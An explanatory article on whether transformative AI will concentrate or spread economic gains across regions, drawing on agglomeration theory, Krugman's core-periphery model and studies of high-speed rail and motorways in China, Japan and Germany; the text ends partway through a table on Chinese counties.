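# Will Transformative AI Concentrate or Spread Economic Gains Across Regions?

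## What it means for gains to concentrate or spread

Artificial intelligence (AI) may greatly increase what economies produce, and economists disagree about which places will benefit. The gains could concentrate in places that are already rich, such as big cities and the countries where the leading AI companies work. Poorer and more remote places could also use AI to catch up. This is a question in spatial economics, which studies why economic activity happens where it does. Economists have asked the same question about railways, electricity, motorways and the internet.

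Forecasts disagree on whether AI will concentrate or spread economic gains. In its research briefing *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics expects major cities with skilled workforces and large professional-services sectors to pull further ahead. In *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America*, Jayakumar (2024) reports the opposite forecast, that some once-struggling midsize cities in the American Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South may benefit as the technology spreads.

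Two people can disagree like this without either being wrong, because they may have different kinds of AI in mind or be measuring different things. Leigh (2026) argues in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that AI could narrow wage gaps between workers and still make society more unequal, because the owners of capital stand to gain most. Inequality would then fall if measured by wages but rise if measured by wealth.

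### Transformative AI

Since 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy has used the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It later published a note because most readers underestimated how large a change this meant. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and on these measures the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

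Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This definition concerns effects, while the related term "artificial general intelligence" concerns abilities, above all how versatile a system is, according to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford University. Economists often combine the two. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) writes of systems that advance towards mastering every kind of cognitive work humans can do. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a 2025 conference at which they asked economists to assume such a technology and work out the consequences. The term transformative AI therefore also includes AI that can do most of the work people now do for pay.

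Which regions gain depends partly on how much paid work AI does itself. If AI mostly makes employees more productive, a region's gain depends on its workers and employers. If AI does most paid work itself, wages matter less, and much more depends on where the AI's owners live and which governments can tax them.

### Regions, cores and peripheries

A region is a part of a country with its own economy, such as a state, a province, or a city and its commuter towns. The core of an economy consists of its large, rich, well-connected places. Firms and workers there become more productive by being near many others, an advantage economists call agglomeration economies. The periphery consists of the smaller, poorer or more remote places. Both terms are relative, so a provincial capital is part of the core compared with the villages around it but part of the periphery compared with the national capital.

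Whether gains appear to concentrate or spread can depend on how regions are defined. If a state's main city booms while its small towns shrink, the statewide average may show the state catching up even as its counties grow further apart. Redding (2024) notes in *Spatial Economics*, a survey of the field, that the field's methods apply at any scale from a city block to the whole world, but that different forces dominate at different scales. Commuting matters most within a city, while trade in goods and migration matter most between cities.

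People also ask whether AI will widen gaps between countries. The United Nations Development Programme's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could increase inequality between countries because they start from such uneven positions. People move much less freely between countries than between regions of the same country, and no world government taxes rich countries to pay for schools in poor ones. Inequality between countries and inequality within them can also move in opposite directions. For example, a poor country whose capital city makes good use of AI may gain on rich countries while its own provinces fall behind the capital. Most of what follows concerns regions within a country, and countries are compared where the evidence calls for it.

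### Production, income, wealth and the power to decide

An almost fully automated factory could bring production to a small town while barely changing residents' income, wealth or decision-making power. Official statistics would count the output as the town's, but the factory's few well-paid engineers might commute from a city an hour away, its shareholders might live in a financial centre, and managers in yet another place might decide whether it stays open.

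A city's output can also grow while its retail sales fall. In the first half of 2026, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a place produces) grew 6.8 percent in Hefei, a Chinese centre for memory chips, and the city's electronics output rose 93 percent. These figures come from *AI热潮下合肥等城市领跑增长 长春等老工业基地大幅落后* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial portal CFi.CN of how AI demand is dividing the country's cities. Yet retail sales fell even in the booming technology cities, which the portal attributes to automated production and heavy use of temporary workers. Retail sales are only a rough stand-in for income, since households may also be saving more, but GDP figures alone would not show the fall.

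Local people may not get new jobs in their area either. Coughter, reviewing American programmes that try to bring jobs to particular areas, reports that the jobs may go to commuters or to people who have just moved in.

Residents receive income from work and from owning assets. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US central bank, reports that the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52 percent of all income in 2024. Wealth is more concentrated, with the richest tenth holding 59 percent and the poorer half less than 3 percent. These household figures do not directly measure differences between regions, but they show how wages in two regions could become equal while the gap in wealth grows, because reinvested returns compound for those who already own assets.

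Decision-making power includes control over who may use an AI model and at what price, where a company invests, and which government's rules apply. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list it as a challenge separate from income distribution, a useful distinction because the two can move in opposite directions. A chapter by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, in the conference volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, argues that AI could collect and process the local knowledge that once made it sensible to leave decisions to people on the spot. A bank branch might then earn more while its manager loses any say over loans.

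### Gaps, ratios and convergence

Two people who look only at residents' income can still disagree about whether a gap has closed. This can happen in a hypothetical economy with one core and one periphery, where AI raises income per person in both.

| Income per person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 60 | 84 |
| Periphery | 40 | 60 |
| Gap (core minus periphery) | 20 | 24 |
| Ratio (core divided by periphery) | 1.5 | 1.4 |

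The periphery grew by 50 percent and the core by 40 percent, so the ratio of the core's income to the periphery's fell from 1.5 to 1.4. But the gap in money widened from 20 to 24, because the core started with a higher income. The periphery would have had to grow by 60 percent to keep the gap from widening. If the two places kept growing at 50 and 40 percent, the gap in money would widen for two more periods, then shrink, and the periphery would overtake the core in the sixth period. A politician in the periphery could truthfully say during the first three periods that the gap was widening, even though the periphery was growing faster.

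Economists usually compare places by the ratio of their incomes per person. Convergence means poorer places are catching up with richer ones on this measure, and divergence means they are falling further behind. Convergence tends to be slow. A common rule of thumb is that about 2 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, so half the gap is left after 35 years. Some estimates are about twice as fast, but they still leave half the gap after 16 or 17 years.

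Income per person can also make a place that is losing residents look better off. If the periphery in the example had 100 residents before and 60 after, its total income would fall from 4,000 to 3,600 while income per person rose from 40 to 60. Ignoring living costs can overstate the core's advantage. Redding explains that land is expensive in dense places, and that people accept the cost because wages are higher or life is more attractive there. Part of the core's 84 therefore goes on rent, and the gap in what people can buy may be smaller than 24.

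### Relocation and creation

When a place gains jobs after a new road or a tax break, some may be jobs that would not otherwise exist (creation), while others have moved from somewhere else (relocation).

Simple comparisons between places mix new jobs with jobs that have moved. Suppose two towns have 100 jobs each and the government builds a road to one of them. Five new jobs appear there, and ten existing jobs move over from the other town. The connected town now has 115 jobs and its neighbour 90. The difference between them is 25, but the country has only five more jobs than before. The ten jobs that moved count twice, as a gain in one town and a loss in the other.

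A large share of the jobs a place gains can come from neighbouring places. The American government gives tax relief to investors in low-income areas called Opportunity Zones. The Better Cities Project, a group that writes about city policy, reports an estimate that about 84 percent of the jobs added inside the zones came from neighbouring low-income areas. Fewer than one in eight of the new jobs went to residents of the zones or of other low-income communities. In Britain, Einiö and Overman found that a scheme supporting local businesses in deprived areas displaced jobs from nearby areas outside the scheme. They detected no overall effect on employment in the areas it covered.

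Relocation can still spread gains. A job that moves from a thriving city to a struggling town leaves the national total unchanged but narrows the gap between the two places. The problem with the Opportunity Zone figure is that the jobs came largely from other poor neighbourhoods.

### How economists estimate what a place gained

Towns that get a fast railway may grow afterwards, but they might have grown without it. One way to deal with this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in connected towns with the change in unconnected ones. Suppose income per person rises from 100 to 118 over ten years in connected towns, and from 90 to 101 in unconnected towns. The estimated effect of the railway is 18 minus 11, or 7. Subtracting the 11 removes whatever affected all the towns alike, such as a national boom.

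The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the railway, the connected towns would also have gained 11. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before the railway opened. They can also limit the comparison to towns that were alike in size or industry, which requires only a weaker version of the assumption, that trends were parallel among similar towns. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a test of causal analysis, states this version formally.

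Governments seldom choose at random which places to connect. They may favor towns they expect to boom, or towns in trouble. Economists therefore look for an instrument, an outside cause that influenced which places got connected but affected how they fared in no other way. For American motorways, they have used the interstate network plan from about 1947, which planners drew up under a mandate to serve military purposes. Cities with more roads on the plan got more roads. If the planners ignored cities' economic prospects, later differences between cities with many planned roads and cities with few reflect the effect of the roads. Other researchers study small places that got a road only because they lay between two large cities.

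Data can show whether an instrument predicts who got connected. It is much harder to test whether the instrument had any other effect, so the claim that it had none rests mostly on argument. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) calls instruments a "silver bullet" and adds that the challenge in practice is to find a valid one.

Both designs estimate only how connected places did relative to others, and the others may have changed too. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that the policy may also affect a neighbouring unconnected town used for comparison. The estimate of 7 above could mean that the connected towns gained 7, or that they gained nothing and their neighbours lost 7 because of the railway.

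Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Regional Data in Macroeconomics*, describes a case in which a regional subsidy has no effect on national employment. Workers can move freely between regions, but their total number is fixed, and one region starts to subsidise production. With 50 regions and plausible numbers, a 1 percent subsidy might raise employment in that region by 1.96 percent and lower it by 0.04 percent in each of the other 49. Difference-in-differences correctly measures the region's 2 percent gain relative to the others, but the 49 losses, each too small to notice, cancel out the region's gain. The national effect can also be larger than the local one. In a second case, the government spends money in one region, nobody moves, and residents spend part of their extra income on goods from elsewhere, so the other regions gain too.

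Moll, in *The Missing Intercept Problem*, puts the point in one equation. Let *y* be a region's output, *x* the public spending it receives and *X* average spending across all regions:

*y* = *α* + *βx* + *γX*

Here *β* is the effect of a region's own spending, and *γ* is the effect of average spending, *X*, on every region. The national effect is *β* + *γ*. A comparison between regions recovers only *β*, because *X* is the same everywhere and cancels out. The effect *γ* may be negative if workers and firms move towards the spending, or positive if regions buy one another's goods. To estimate *γ*, economists need a model of how regions affect each other, or evidence on national totals.

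This problem is worse for AI than for a railway. A railway stops at only some towns, but a new chatbot becomes available on the same day in every town with an internet connection, so there is no untouched group to compare with. Economists can still compare places where AI could do or change much of the work with places where it could change little. This comparison shows how the two groups' outcomes differ, but it leaves out any effect AI had on both.

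## Agglomeration: why a better connection can drain or revive a weaker place

A new railway makes it easier for a remote town to sell to the big city, and for the city's firms to sell to the town. Sometimes the town loses activity because stronger places can now more easily serve or attract its customers, firms and workers. Economists call this the drain effect (also the siphon or straw effect). In other cases, firms move out to the town because it is cheaper. The outcome depends on the forces that pull activity together and the forces that push it apart, and a better connection weakens both.

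### What pulls activity together and what pushes it apart

The simplest reason for firms to cluster is the size of the market. A factory that costs a lot to build pays off only if it produces a lot, so a firm builds few factories and puts them near most of its customers to save on shipping. The factories' workers are customers too, so the market grows further.

*Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (Krugman, 1991) restates three further reasons that the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall gave for firms in the same industry to locate near each other. Workers with a rare skill find jobs more easily where several employers need that skill, and those employers fill vacancies more easily. Specialised suppliers need many customers nearby to stay in business. Firms also learn from their neighbours. *A Spatial Knowledge Economy* (Davis and Dingel, 2019) presents a theory of cities based only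 on the exchange of ideas, and this theory can explain why skilled workers earn a larger premium in bigger cities.

Clustering also has drawbacks. Land becomes expensive, roads fill up, commutes lengthen and, as Redding notes, disease spreads. Firms that crowd together bid up wages and compete for the same customers. Customers who cannot or will not move, such as farmers or pensioners who stay near their families, give firms a reason to produce elsewhere.

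Ottaviano (2008) explains why this trade-off needs both transport costs and economies of scale. If small plants were as efficient as large ones, firms would avoid transport costs by building a small plant beside every group of customers, known as "backyard capitalism". If transport cost nothing, distance would not matter. According to the scientific background to Krugman's Nobel Prize (2008), economists had written about the trade-off since the 1950s but lacked a full model that explained where both firms and customers settle.

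### A firm choosing between one plant and two

Suppose a firm sells 80 units in the core and 20 in the periphery. A plant costs 100, however much it makes. Each unit costs a further 10 to make in the core and 9 in the periphery, where wages are lower. Shipping a unit between the two places costs *t*. The firm can supply its customers in three ways:

- Plants in both places cost 2 × 100 + 80 × 10 + 20 × 9 = 1180, with nothing to ship.
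- A core plant alone costs 100 + 100 × 10 + 20*t* = 1100 + 20*t*.
- A periphery plant alone costs 100 + 100 × 9 + 80*t* = 1000 + 80*t*.

| Shipping cost *t* | Both plants | Core plant alone | Periphery plant alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1180 | 1260 | 1640 | Both |
| 3 | 1180 | 1160 | 1240 | Core alone |
| 1 | 1180 | 1120 | 1080 | Periphery alone |

When shipping costs 8, the firm runs both plants. If a new road cuts the cost to 3, a second plant no longer pays for itself, so the firm closes the one in the periphery. If a further improvement cuts the cost to 1, the firm makes everything in the periphery. The periphery's output falls from 20 units to zero after the first improvement, then rises to 100 after the second.

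The firm gives up the periphery plant when *t* falls below 4, but moves all production to the periphery when *t* falls below about 1.67. A core plant has to ship only 20 units while a periphery plant has to ship 80, so producing in the core saves 60*t* on shipping. That saving shrinks as shipping gets cheaper, while the periphery's lower production cost saves 100 at any *t*. Below about 1.67, the production saving is larger.

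At *t* = 3 the firm saves only 20 by closing the periphery plant, but the periphery loses the 280 that the firm spent on production there (100 for the plant and 180 to make 20 units).

With other numbers, the drain or the revival would not happen. If a plant cost 50 instead of 100, the firm would go straight from two plants to a single one in the periphery as shipping got cheaper, and the periphery would never lose its plant. If a unit cost 10 to make in both places, a single plant in the core would be cheapest at any *t* between 0 and 5, so there would be no revival.

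The moves may also take years. Suppose the firm has already paid for its core plant when *t* falls to 1. Continuing to produce there costs 1020, while switching to a new plant in the periphery costs 1080, so the firm stays until the old plant needs replacing.

### Krugman's core-periphery model

In the example, customers stay where they are. In Krugman's 1991 model many of the customers are factory workers, who can move to where the factories are. The model works as follows:

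1. Two regions start out exactly alike. Farming needs land, so farmers cannot move, and half of them live in each region. Factory workers can live in either.
2. Everyone spends a share *μ* of their income on manufactured goods and the rest on farm goods. Manufactured goods come in many varieties, and *σ* measures how readily buyers switch between them.
3. Each variety has a fixed cost, so one firm makes it in one place. A low *σ* goes with large economies of scale.
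4. Farm goods travel free. When a firm sends a manufactured good to the other region, only a fraction *T* arrives, as if the rest had melted on the way. A higher *T* therefore means a better connection.
5. Workers move to the region where their wages buy more.

If a few workers move from the southern region to the northern one, the northern market grows and firms there can pay more. Northern workers' wages also go further, because more of the goods they buy are made locally and have no transport costs. But northern firms now compete with more rivals to sell to the same farmers, which lowers what they can pay. If the two gains outweigh the extra competition, more workers follow until one region has all the factories. Otherwise, the migrants move back.

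In Krugman's calculation, with *σ* = 4 and *μ* = 0.3, workers spread evenly between regions when half of each shipment is lost in transit (*T* = 0.5), but gather in one region when only a quarter is lost (*T* = 0.75).

Krugman also asked whether a single firm could profit by leaving once all the factories were in one region. With these values of *σ* and *μ*, leaving pays if *v* is greater than 1, where

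*v* = ½ × *T*¹·² × (1.3*T*³ + 0.7/*T*³)

The term 1.3*T*³ stands for sales to the core, which fall because the firm now has to ship its goods there. The term 0.7/*T*³ stands for sales in the periphery, where the firm has an advantage because its rivals have to ship their goods in. *T*¹·² reflects the higher wages the firm must pay because its workers have to import almost everything else they buy. At *T* = 0.5, *v* is about 1.25, so leaving is profitable. At *T* = 0.75, *v* is about 0.78, so the firm stays.

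Leaving the core stops being worthwhile once *T* passes about 0.58, which Redding calls the sustain point. An even spread of factories doesn't break up on its own until *T* reaches the break point, about 0.61 according to a formula in Puga (1996), *The rise and fall of regional inequalities*. Between the two points, either concentration or an even spread can last, so the outcome depends on where the factories start. Beyond the break point, a tiny head start decides which region becomes the core.

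Evidence that accidents have such lasting effects is mixed. Redding cites a study of the wartime bombing of Japanese cities that found none. Another study found that American portage sites, where river traders once had to move their goods overland, still shape where people live, long after the original advantage disappeared.

Krugman used the model to interpret American history. In the early nineteenth century most Americans farmed, and small towns supplied their local areas. Factories, railways and rising spending on manufactured goods then broke the link between industry and farmland, and industry gathered in a few regions. Krugman called the model vastly oversimplified, and he wrote in *What's New About the New Economic Geography?* (1998) that the mathematical tricks behind such models "preclude any claims of generality".

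The periphery never revives in this model. Once *T* is high enough for factories to gather in one region, raising it further leaves them there, and location stops mattering only when shipping is free.

### Why the gap may widen and then narrow

In *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, Krugman and Venables (1995) reached a different result by assuming that workers cannot move. Their model has two identical countries. Factories buy some of their inputs from other factories, so each gains from being near its suppliers and business customers.

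When trade costs are high, both countries have industry. When trade costs fall below a critical level, industry gathers in one country. Wages tend to rise there, while real wages fall in the other country because people now have to import most manufactured goods and pay for shipping. As trade costs keep falling, firms save less by being near suppliers and customers, but wages are still lower in the country that lost industry. Eventually the savings from lower wages exceed the savings from being nearby, and industry moves back.

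The income gap between the two countries therefore widens and then narrows as trade costs fall. In the main example, both countries have the same amount of industry if a firm must send three units for one to arrive. This even split becomes unstable when that number falls to about 1.9, and the wage gap disappears as the number approaches 1. The core's real wages may fall during this last stage.

*Integration and the Competitiveness of Peripheral Industry*, an earlier working paper, describes the same sequence for a large central economy and a small peripheral one with lower wages. Its setup is closer to the two-plant example, where the places differ in size from the start.

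Krugman and Venables offered their one-cause history of the world "with tongue firmly in cheek" and thought changes in production technology had probably mattered more than transport costs. Economists have also read the European record in opposite ways. Puga cites evidence that industries with large economies of scale were concentrated near the core early in European integration and slightly less so in the 1980s, which fits the inverted U. According to *Regional Integration, Scale Economies and Industry Location in the European Union*, industry in a customs union can spread to the periphery first and concentrate in the core later, and the European data fit that order.

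Puga built a more general model that includes both earlier ones as special cases, and found that the outcome depends on migration. If workers move freely, cheaper trade concentrates industry for good, but if they cannot move, industry concentrates at first and spreads out again as trade costs keep falling. In one of Puga's examples without migration, industry stops being evenly spread when trade costs fall to the point where a firm must ship 1.57 units for one to arrive, and becomes even again when it must ship only 1.21.

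Migration also separates the gap in production from the gap in income. Workers who leave a poor region for a rich one make industry more concentrated, but they also bring wages in the two places closer together. Puga's figures from the 1990s fit this pattern:

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in regions or states with output per person below 75 percent of the average | 25 percent | Under 2 percent |
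| Share of people in the regions or states with the densest manufacturing, which held about half of manufacturing jobs | 45 percent | 21 percent |

Americans moved between states far more than Europeans moved between regions. American industry was also more concentrated, and incomes were more equal across states. The comparison doesn't prove that migration caused these differences, since the European regions also belonged to countries with different laws and histories.

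### The argument that a better connection drains a place

The drain argument has four premises, each open to an objection.

1. *A better connection makes it cheaper for core firms to serve customers in the periphery.* But it also makes it cheaper for periphery firms to sell in the core, where there are more customers. And it makes little difference to services that someone has to provide in person, such as childcare or plumbing, unless the customers travel.
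2. *Core firms gain so much from scale that they prefer to serve both places from one site.* This is more plausible for a car maker than for a hairdresser, who would save little by running one enormous salon. If most local jobs are in small-scale services, firms have less reason to leave.
3. *A firm that picks a single site picks the core, because it has more customers.* Lower production costs can outweigh this, as they do at *t* = 1 in the two-plant example. A smaller place may also have a good position. Ikeda, Aizawa and Gaspar (2026), in *Bifurcation mechanism at a sustain point of a long narrow economy*, point to the Japanese city of Nagoya, which lies between Tokyo and Osaka and grew significantly between the 1950s and 2020.
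4. *Workers follow the firms and take their spending with them, so more firms leave.* Many people stay where their family, home and language are. When Puga wrote, only about 1 percent of workers in the European Union worked in a member state other than the one where they were born. If people stay, wages in the periphery may fall until firms come back.

If all four premises hold, the periphery loses production, but the people who stay need not become poorer. In Puga's model with migration, those who remain in farming each have more land and so produce more, and their higher wages make up for the higher price of manufactured goods. Baldwin and Forslid's *The Core-Periphery Model and Endogenous Growth* (1999) is less hopeful. In its model, clustering speeds up growth, which reduces the periphery's losses when industry suddenly concentrates but doesn't reverse them.

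### The argument that a better connection revives a place

The revival argument also has four premises.

1. *Workers and land cost less in the periphery.* This may not be true of workers if unions and employers agree wages for a whole country. Puga suggests that national wage-setting, together with low migration, may explain why better infrastructure failed to help southern Italy catch up with the north. Southern firms paid similar wages but had a smaller market and industrial base. Poor connections had protected them from northern competitors, and better ones removed that protection.
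2. *Firms can produce almost as efficiently there as in the core.* Workers in the core may produce more because they have better suppliers and more people to learn from. If wages in the periphery are 10 percent lower but each worker produces 20 percent less, labour costs per unit are 12.5 percent higher.
3. *Connections improve enough for lower costs to outweigh distance.* They may improve only part of the way. If *t* falls from 8 to 3 in the two-plant example and stays there, the periphery suffers the drain and never sees the revival.
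4. *The firms that arrive provide good work for local people.* Puga (2008), in *Agglomeration and cross-border infrastructure*, notes that better transport and communication let firms separate innovation and management from production, so a small town may get only the factory. If skilled workers left during the drain, the new factory may also struggle to hire.

Both arguments can be true, because each may hold at a different level of transport costs. People may disagree about a particular railway or road because they have different views on how much it will cut transport costs, whether residents will move, and whether local wages will adjust.

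### Conditions that decide the outcome

| Condition | A drain is more likely if | A revival is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of distance | It falls from high to middling | It falls close to zero |
| Economies of scale | They are large | They are small |
| Spending | Much goes on things that firms can supply from afar | Much goes on services that need someone on the spot |
| Migration | Workers leave easily | Workers stay |
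| Production costs | They are similar everywhere | They are clearly lower in the periphery |

The effect also depends on the kind of connection. In *The Core–Periphery Model and Endogenous Growth* (Baldwin and Forslid, 2000), making goods cheaper to trade concentrates activity, while making ideas easier to share spreads it, because knowledge from the core helps firms elsewhere invent new products and gives them less need to be in the core. A motorway mostly makes goods cheaper to trade, but AI might spread activity by making know-how easier to share.

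Predictions also depend on what causes activity to spread out. In Krugman's model, firms spread out to serve farmers who cannot move, and better transport weakens that force because firms can serve the farmers from afar. Redding points out that models based on scarce land respond quite differently to transport costs. A faster train leaves land in the city centre as scarce as before but reduces the benefit of living near the centre's shops and factories. In these models, better connections can therefore spread activity without first draining the weaker place.

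With more than two places, the layout of the network also matters. Puga's 2008 paper reports that hub-and-spoke networks, in which every line runs to the main city, tend to strengthen that city, while links across national borders tend to reduce its dominance. Good access to customers attracts firms and raises wages. *Regional disparities and efficient transport policies* therefore cautions that investment in transport between regions may not have the effects governments expect. A line between two smaller cities gives each of them more customers. Lines from each to the capital do the same, but also bring more competition from the capital's firms.

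## High-speed rail and motorways: which connected places lost and which gained

In theory, a better transport connection can harm or help the economy of a weaker place. Economists have found both effects in places that got a high-speed railway or a motorway, mainly in China, Japan and Germany. Many of the studies focus on small places that were connected mostly because they lay between two big cities.

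### Counties where fast trains did not stop

In 2004 and 2007 China upgraded about 6,000 km of existing railway so that fast trains could run between its largest cities. These trains stopped only in cities and shared the track with ordinary trains. Counties along the way lost some of their slow services.

*No county left behind?* (Qin, 2017) compared these bypassed counties with counties on other railway lines, before and after the upgrade. The two groups had grown at similar rates until then. Afterwards, GDP in the bypassed counties fell by 3 to 5 percent relative to the others (4 to 6 percent in an earlier version that Qin summarised on a World Bank blog). A drop in investment in buildings and equipment accounted for almost all of the loss, and population changes did not explain it. Services shrank while manufacturing showed no clear effect, which fits a railway that carries people rather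 than goods.

The counties may have become more isolated because they lost slow trains, or investors may have moved their money to the cities, where better connections had raised returns. Qin found the second explanation more convincing but called the evidence for it suggestive. If isolation was the cause, a government could fix the problem by restoring the slow trains.

Qin also roughly compared total losses and gains. A 5 percent loss in each of the 183 affected counties comes to about 77 billion yuan. The upgrade served 80 cities, so the country gained overall if the average city gained more than about 1 billion yuan. Qin estimated 17 to 22 billion per city, which would make the total gain around twenty times the loss. But Qin acknowledged that the estimate for cities is much weaker than the one for counties, because planners chose which cities to serve. The connected cities had higher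 GDP after the upgrade but did not grow faster. If the true gain were a twentieth of the estimate, it would barely cover the counties' losses, even before counting the cost of the upgrade.

### Small places that got a motorway or a station

Places served by a new line can also lose. China built its trunk motorways to connect provincial capitals and cities with more than 500,000 urban residents, and many small counties along the way got a motorway too. Faber (2013) studied these counties in *Trade integration, market size and industrialization*.

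Planners may still have bent routes towards promising counties, so Faber used an instrument. He computed the cheapest route to build between each pair of target cities, then the cheapest set of these routes that joins all the cities, called a least-cost-path spanning tree. A county on this imaginary network was more likely to get a real motorway, whatever its economic prospects. The instrument works only if lying on a cheap route affects growth in no other way. This may not hold, because cheap routes tend to cross flat land, which also suits farms and factories.

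Faber found that, compared with similar counties without a motorway, the small counties that got one had slower GDP growth because their industrial output grew more slowly. They did not necessarily shrink.

Japan offers a longer test because its first high-speed line, the Shinkansen between Tokyo and Osaka, opened in 1964. One aim of the network was to promote growth outside Tokyo. In *To Be Connected or Not to Be Connected?*, Koster, Tabuchi and Thisse (2021) studied 1,412 municipalities, excluding the central municipalities of urban areas because planners probably had those in mind. They compared each municipality's share of national employment in 1957 and 2014. As instruments, they used a 1942 plan for a fast railway towards Beijing, meant to carry soldiers and cargo, and the Shinkansen plan that the Japanese cabinet approved around 1972.

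Municipalities with a station lost employment relative to those without one. The loss ranges from about 10 to 40 percent depending on the calculation, and the paper's preferred estimate is 31 percent. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 52 percent. The 1972 plan also came after the first line had opened. Excluding municipalities on that line and counting only changes since 1972 reduced the estimated loss to about 19 percent, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

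Another objection is that the 1972 plan may have favoured regions that were already declining, since Japan built some later lines in the hope of boosting rural areas. If so, the plan would predict job losses even if the trains had no effect. The study partly addresses this by comparing municipalities within the same prefecture, which removes any decline that the whole prefecture shared. Without instruments, this comparison gives a loss of about 13 percent.

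### Why a stop can hurt a small place

Koster and colleagues attribute the losses partly to long-haul economies, meaning each extra kilometre costs less than the one before. On Japan's railways, travelling twice the distance takes only about 59 percent more time on average, because the Shinkansen is so fast over long distances. On the roads, it takes about 87 percent more.

Suppose a firm's staff visit a supplier in one city and a customer in another equally often. If the firm is halfway between the cities and each trip takes one hour, the total is two hours. If it is in one of the cities, staff need only the long trip, which takes about 1.59 hours because average speed rises with distance. These long-haul economies weaken the middle location's main advantage.

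That advantage is called the hub effect. A firm in the middle can reach customers at both ends without a long journey to either. The market-size effect works against it, because firms prefer to be where most customers are and serve smaller places from there. A better connection strengthens both effects, and the net result depends on the size of the middle place.

The authors' model has two equally large regions at the ends of a line and a smaller region halfway between them. Let *s* be the middle region's share of all customers. Let *a* measure how easily firms can sell to a neighbouring region, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as easily as at home), and let *b* measure the same thing between the two ends. The middle region's share of firms is then

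*m* = (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) + 2*as*/(1 − 2*a* + *b*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Suppose that on the old line *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.04. A new fast line raises *b* to 0.16. If it doesn't stop in the middle, *a* stays at 0.2, and if it does stop there, *a* rises to 0.4.

| Middle region's share of customers | Share of firms, old line | New line without a stop | New line with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
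| 15 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.6 percent | 0 |
| 20 percent | 12.5 percent | 10.5 percent | 11.1 percent |
| 25 percent | 21.9 percent | 19.4 percent | 30.6 percent |

The middle region loses firms at every size if the line has no stop there. With a stop, it gains many firms if it has 25 percent of customers. At 20 percent, it loses firms either way, but fewer with a stop. At 15 percent, it loses all its firms if the train stops and keeps a few if it doesn't, because slow transport had protected them from competitors in the regions at either end.

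These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out migration. It also fixes the total number of firms, so every firm the middle region loses moves to one of the ends. In the Japanese data, the smallest municipalities lost most, as the model predicts, but the estimates by size are too uncertain to show whether the prediction holds.

### Places that gained

The clearest gain was in three German counties with intermediate stops on the high-speed line between Cologne and Frankfurt. Ahlfeldt and Feddersen (2018) estimate in *From periphery to core* that the line raised GDP in these counties by about 8.5 percent on average.

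They also used the line to measure how access to economic activity affects output. A 10 percent increase in the activity within reach of a county raised its output by about 1.2 percent. The benefit of nearby activity halved with every 30 minutes of travel, so almost none remained after 200 minutes. A train that cuts the trip to a city from 90 minutes to 30 therefore makes that city's activity count four times as much.

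Koster and colleagues suggest that the German result differs from theirs because the three counties lie between two of the country's five top cities. Their own sample includes many municipalities far from any large city.

Nagoya, Japan's third-largest urban area, gained for a similar reason. Hayakawa, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *High-speed Rail and the Spatial Distribution of Economic Activity*, modelled the whole Japanese economy to estimate what Japan would look like without the Shinkansen. Workers in the model choose where to live and work, and firms choose where to produce. The researchers used data on which firms buy from which others to estimate how travel time affects business links.

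In this model, Tokyo would have 6.3 percent more jobs without the Shinkansen, and Osaka and nearby Kyoto together would have 4.4 percent more. Nagoya, which lies between Tokyo and Osaka, would have about 23 percent fewer. Many remote areas would be larger, especially on the island of Shikoku, which has no Shinkansen. The railway moved jobs out of the two largest cities, as the government had hoped, but not to the most remote places. The country as a whole still gained, since total welfare would be 6.5 percent lower without the network.

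These are simulated results, so they depend on the model's assumptions. In a test against historical data, the model accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in population density between municipalities in 1996 and more than 70 percent in 1957, before the first line opened. This is reassuring about the general pattern, but much of that pattern comes from lasting features of places, such as land and climate, and would exist without any railway.

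### The dispute over Chinese counties with stations

China has built far more high-speed railway than any other country, and researchers disagree about how its stations affect the surrounding area. *Local economic effects of connecting to China's high-speed rail network* (Zhang and Gibson, 2024) lists 30 recent studies of China, of which 27 report positive effects, two negative and one no significant effect.

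The count is less convincing than it looks. It gives small and large studies equal weight, whereas a meta-analysis would weight each estimate by its precision. Some of the 30 studies were mainly about other subjects, such as carbon emissions or water quality. Most used data for whole prefecture-level cities, which combine an urban core with the surrounding counties, so growth in the core can hide losses in the counties. Also, 23 of the 30 did not account for effects on neighbouring places.

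Zhang and Gibson studied 2,342 Chinese county-level units from 2012 to 2019, when the number with stations rose from fewer than 100 to 460. In their simplest comparison, GDP after a station opened was 2.5 percent lower than if it had grown as in places without one. When they allowed neighbouring places to affect each other, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Because some researchers distrust China's GDP figures, they repeated the analysis with satellite images of night-time lights. In the more accurate of their two sets of images, light levels were 4 to 6 percent lower after a station opened.

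The study then used straight lines between provincial capitals as an instrument. The estimated GDP loss grew to 3.4 percent in the simple comparison, but the effect on night-time lights was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study is therefore better evidence against a large gain than for a loss.

The effects may also differ between kinds of place in ways the average does not show. *The Role of High-Speed Rail in Reshaping Chinese County-Level Economic Structures* (Xiao and Takayama, 2025) followed 353 county-level units along two long lines from 2008 to 2019, separating urban districts, county-level cities (smaller and often quite urban) and mostly rural counties.

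| | Industry, change in output | Services, change in output |
|---|---|---|
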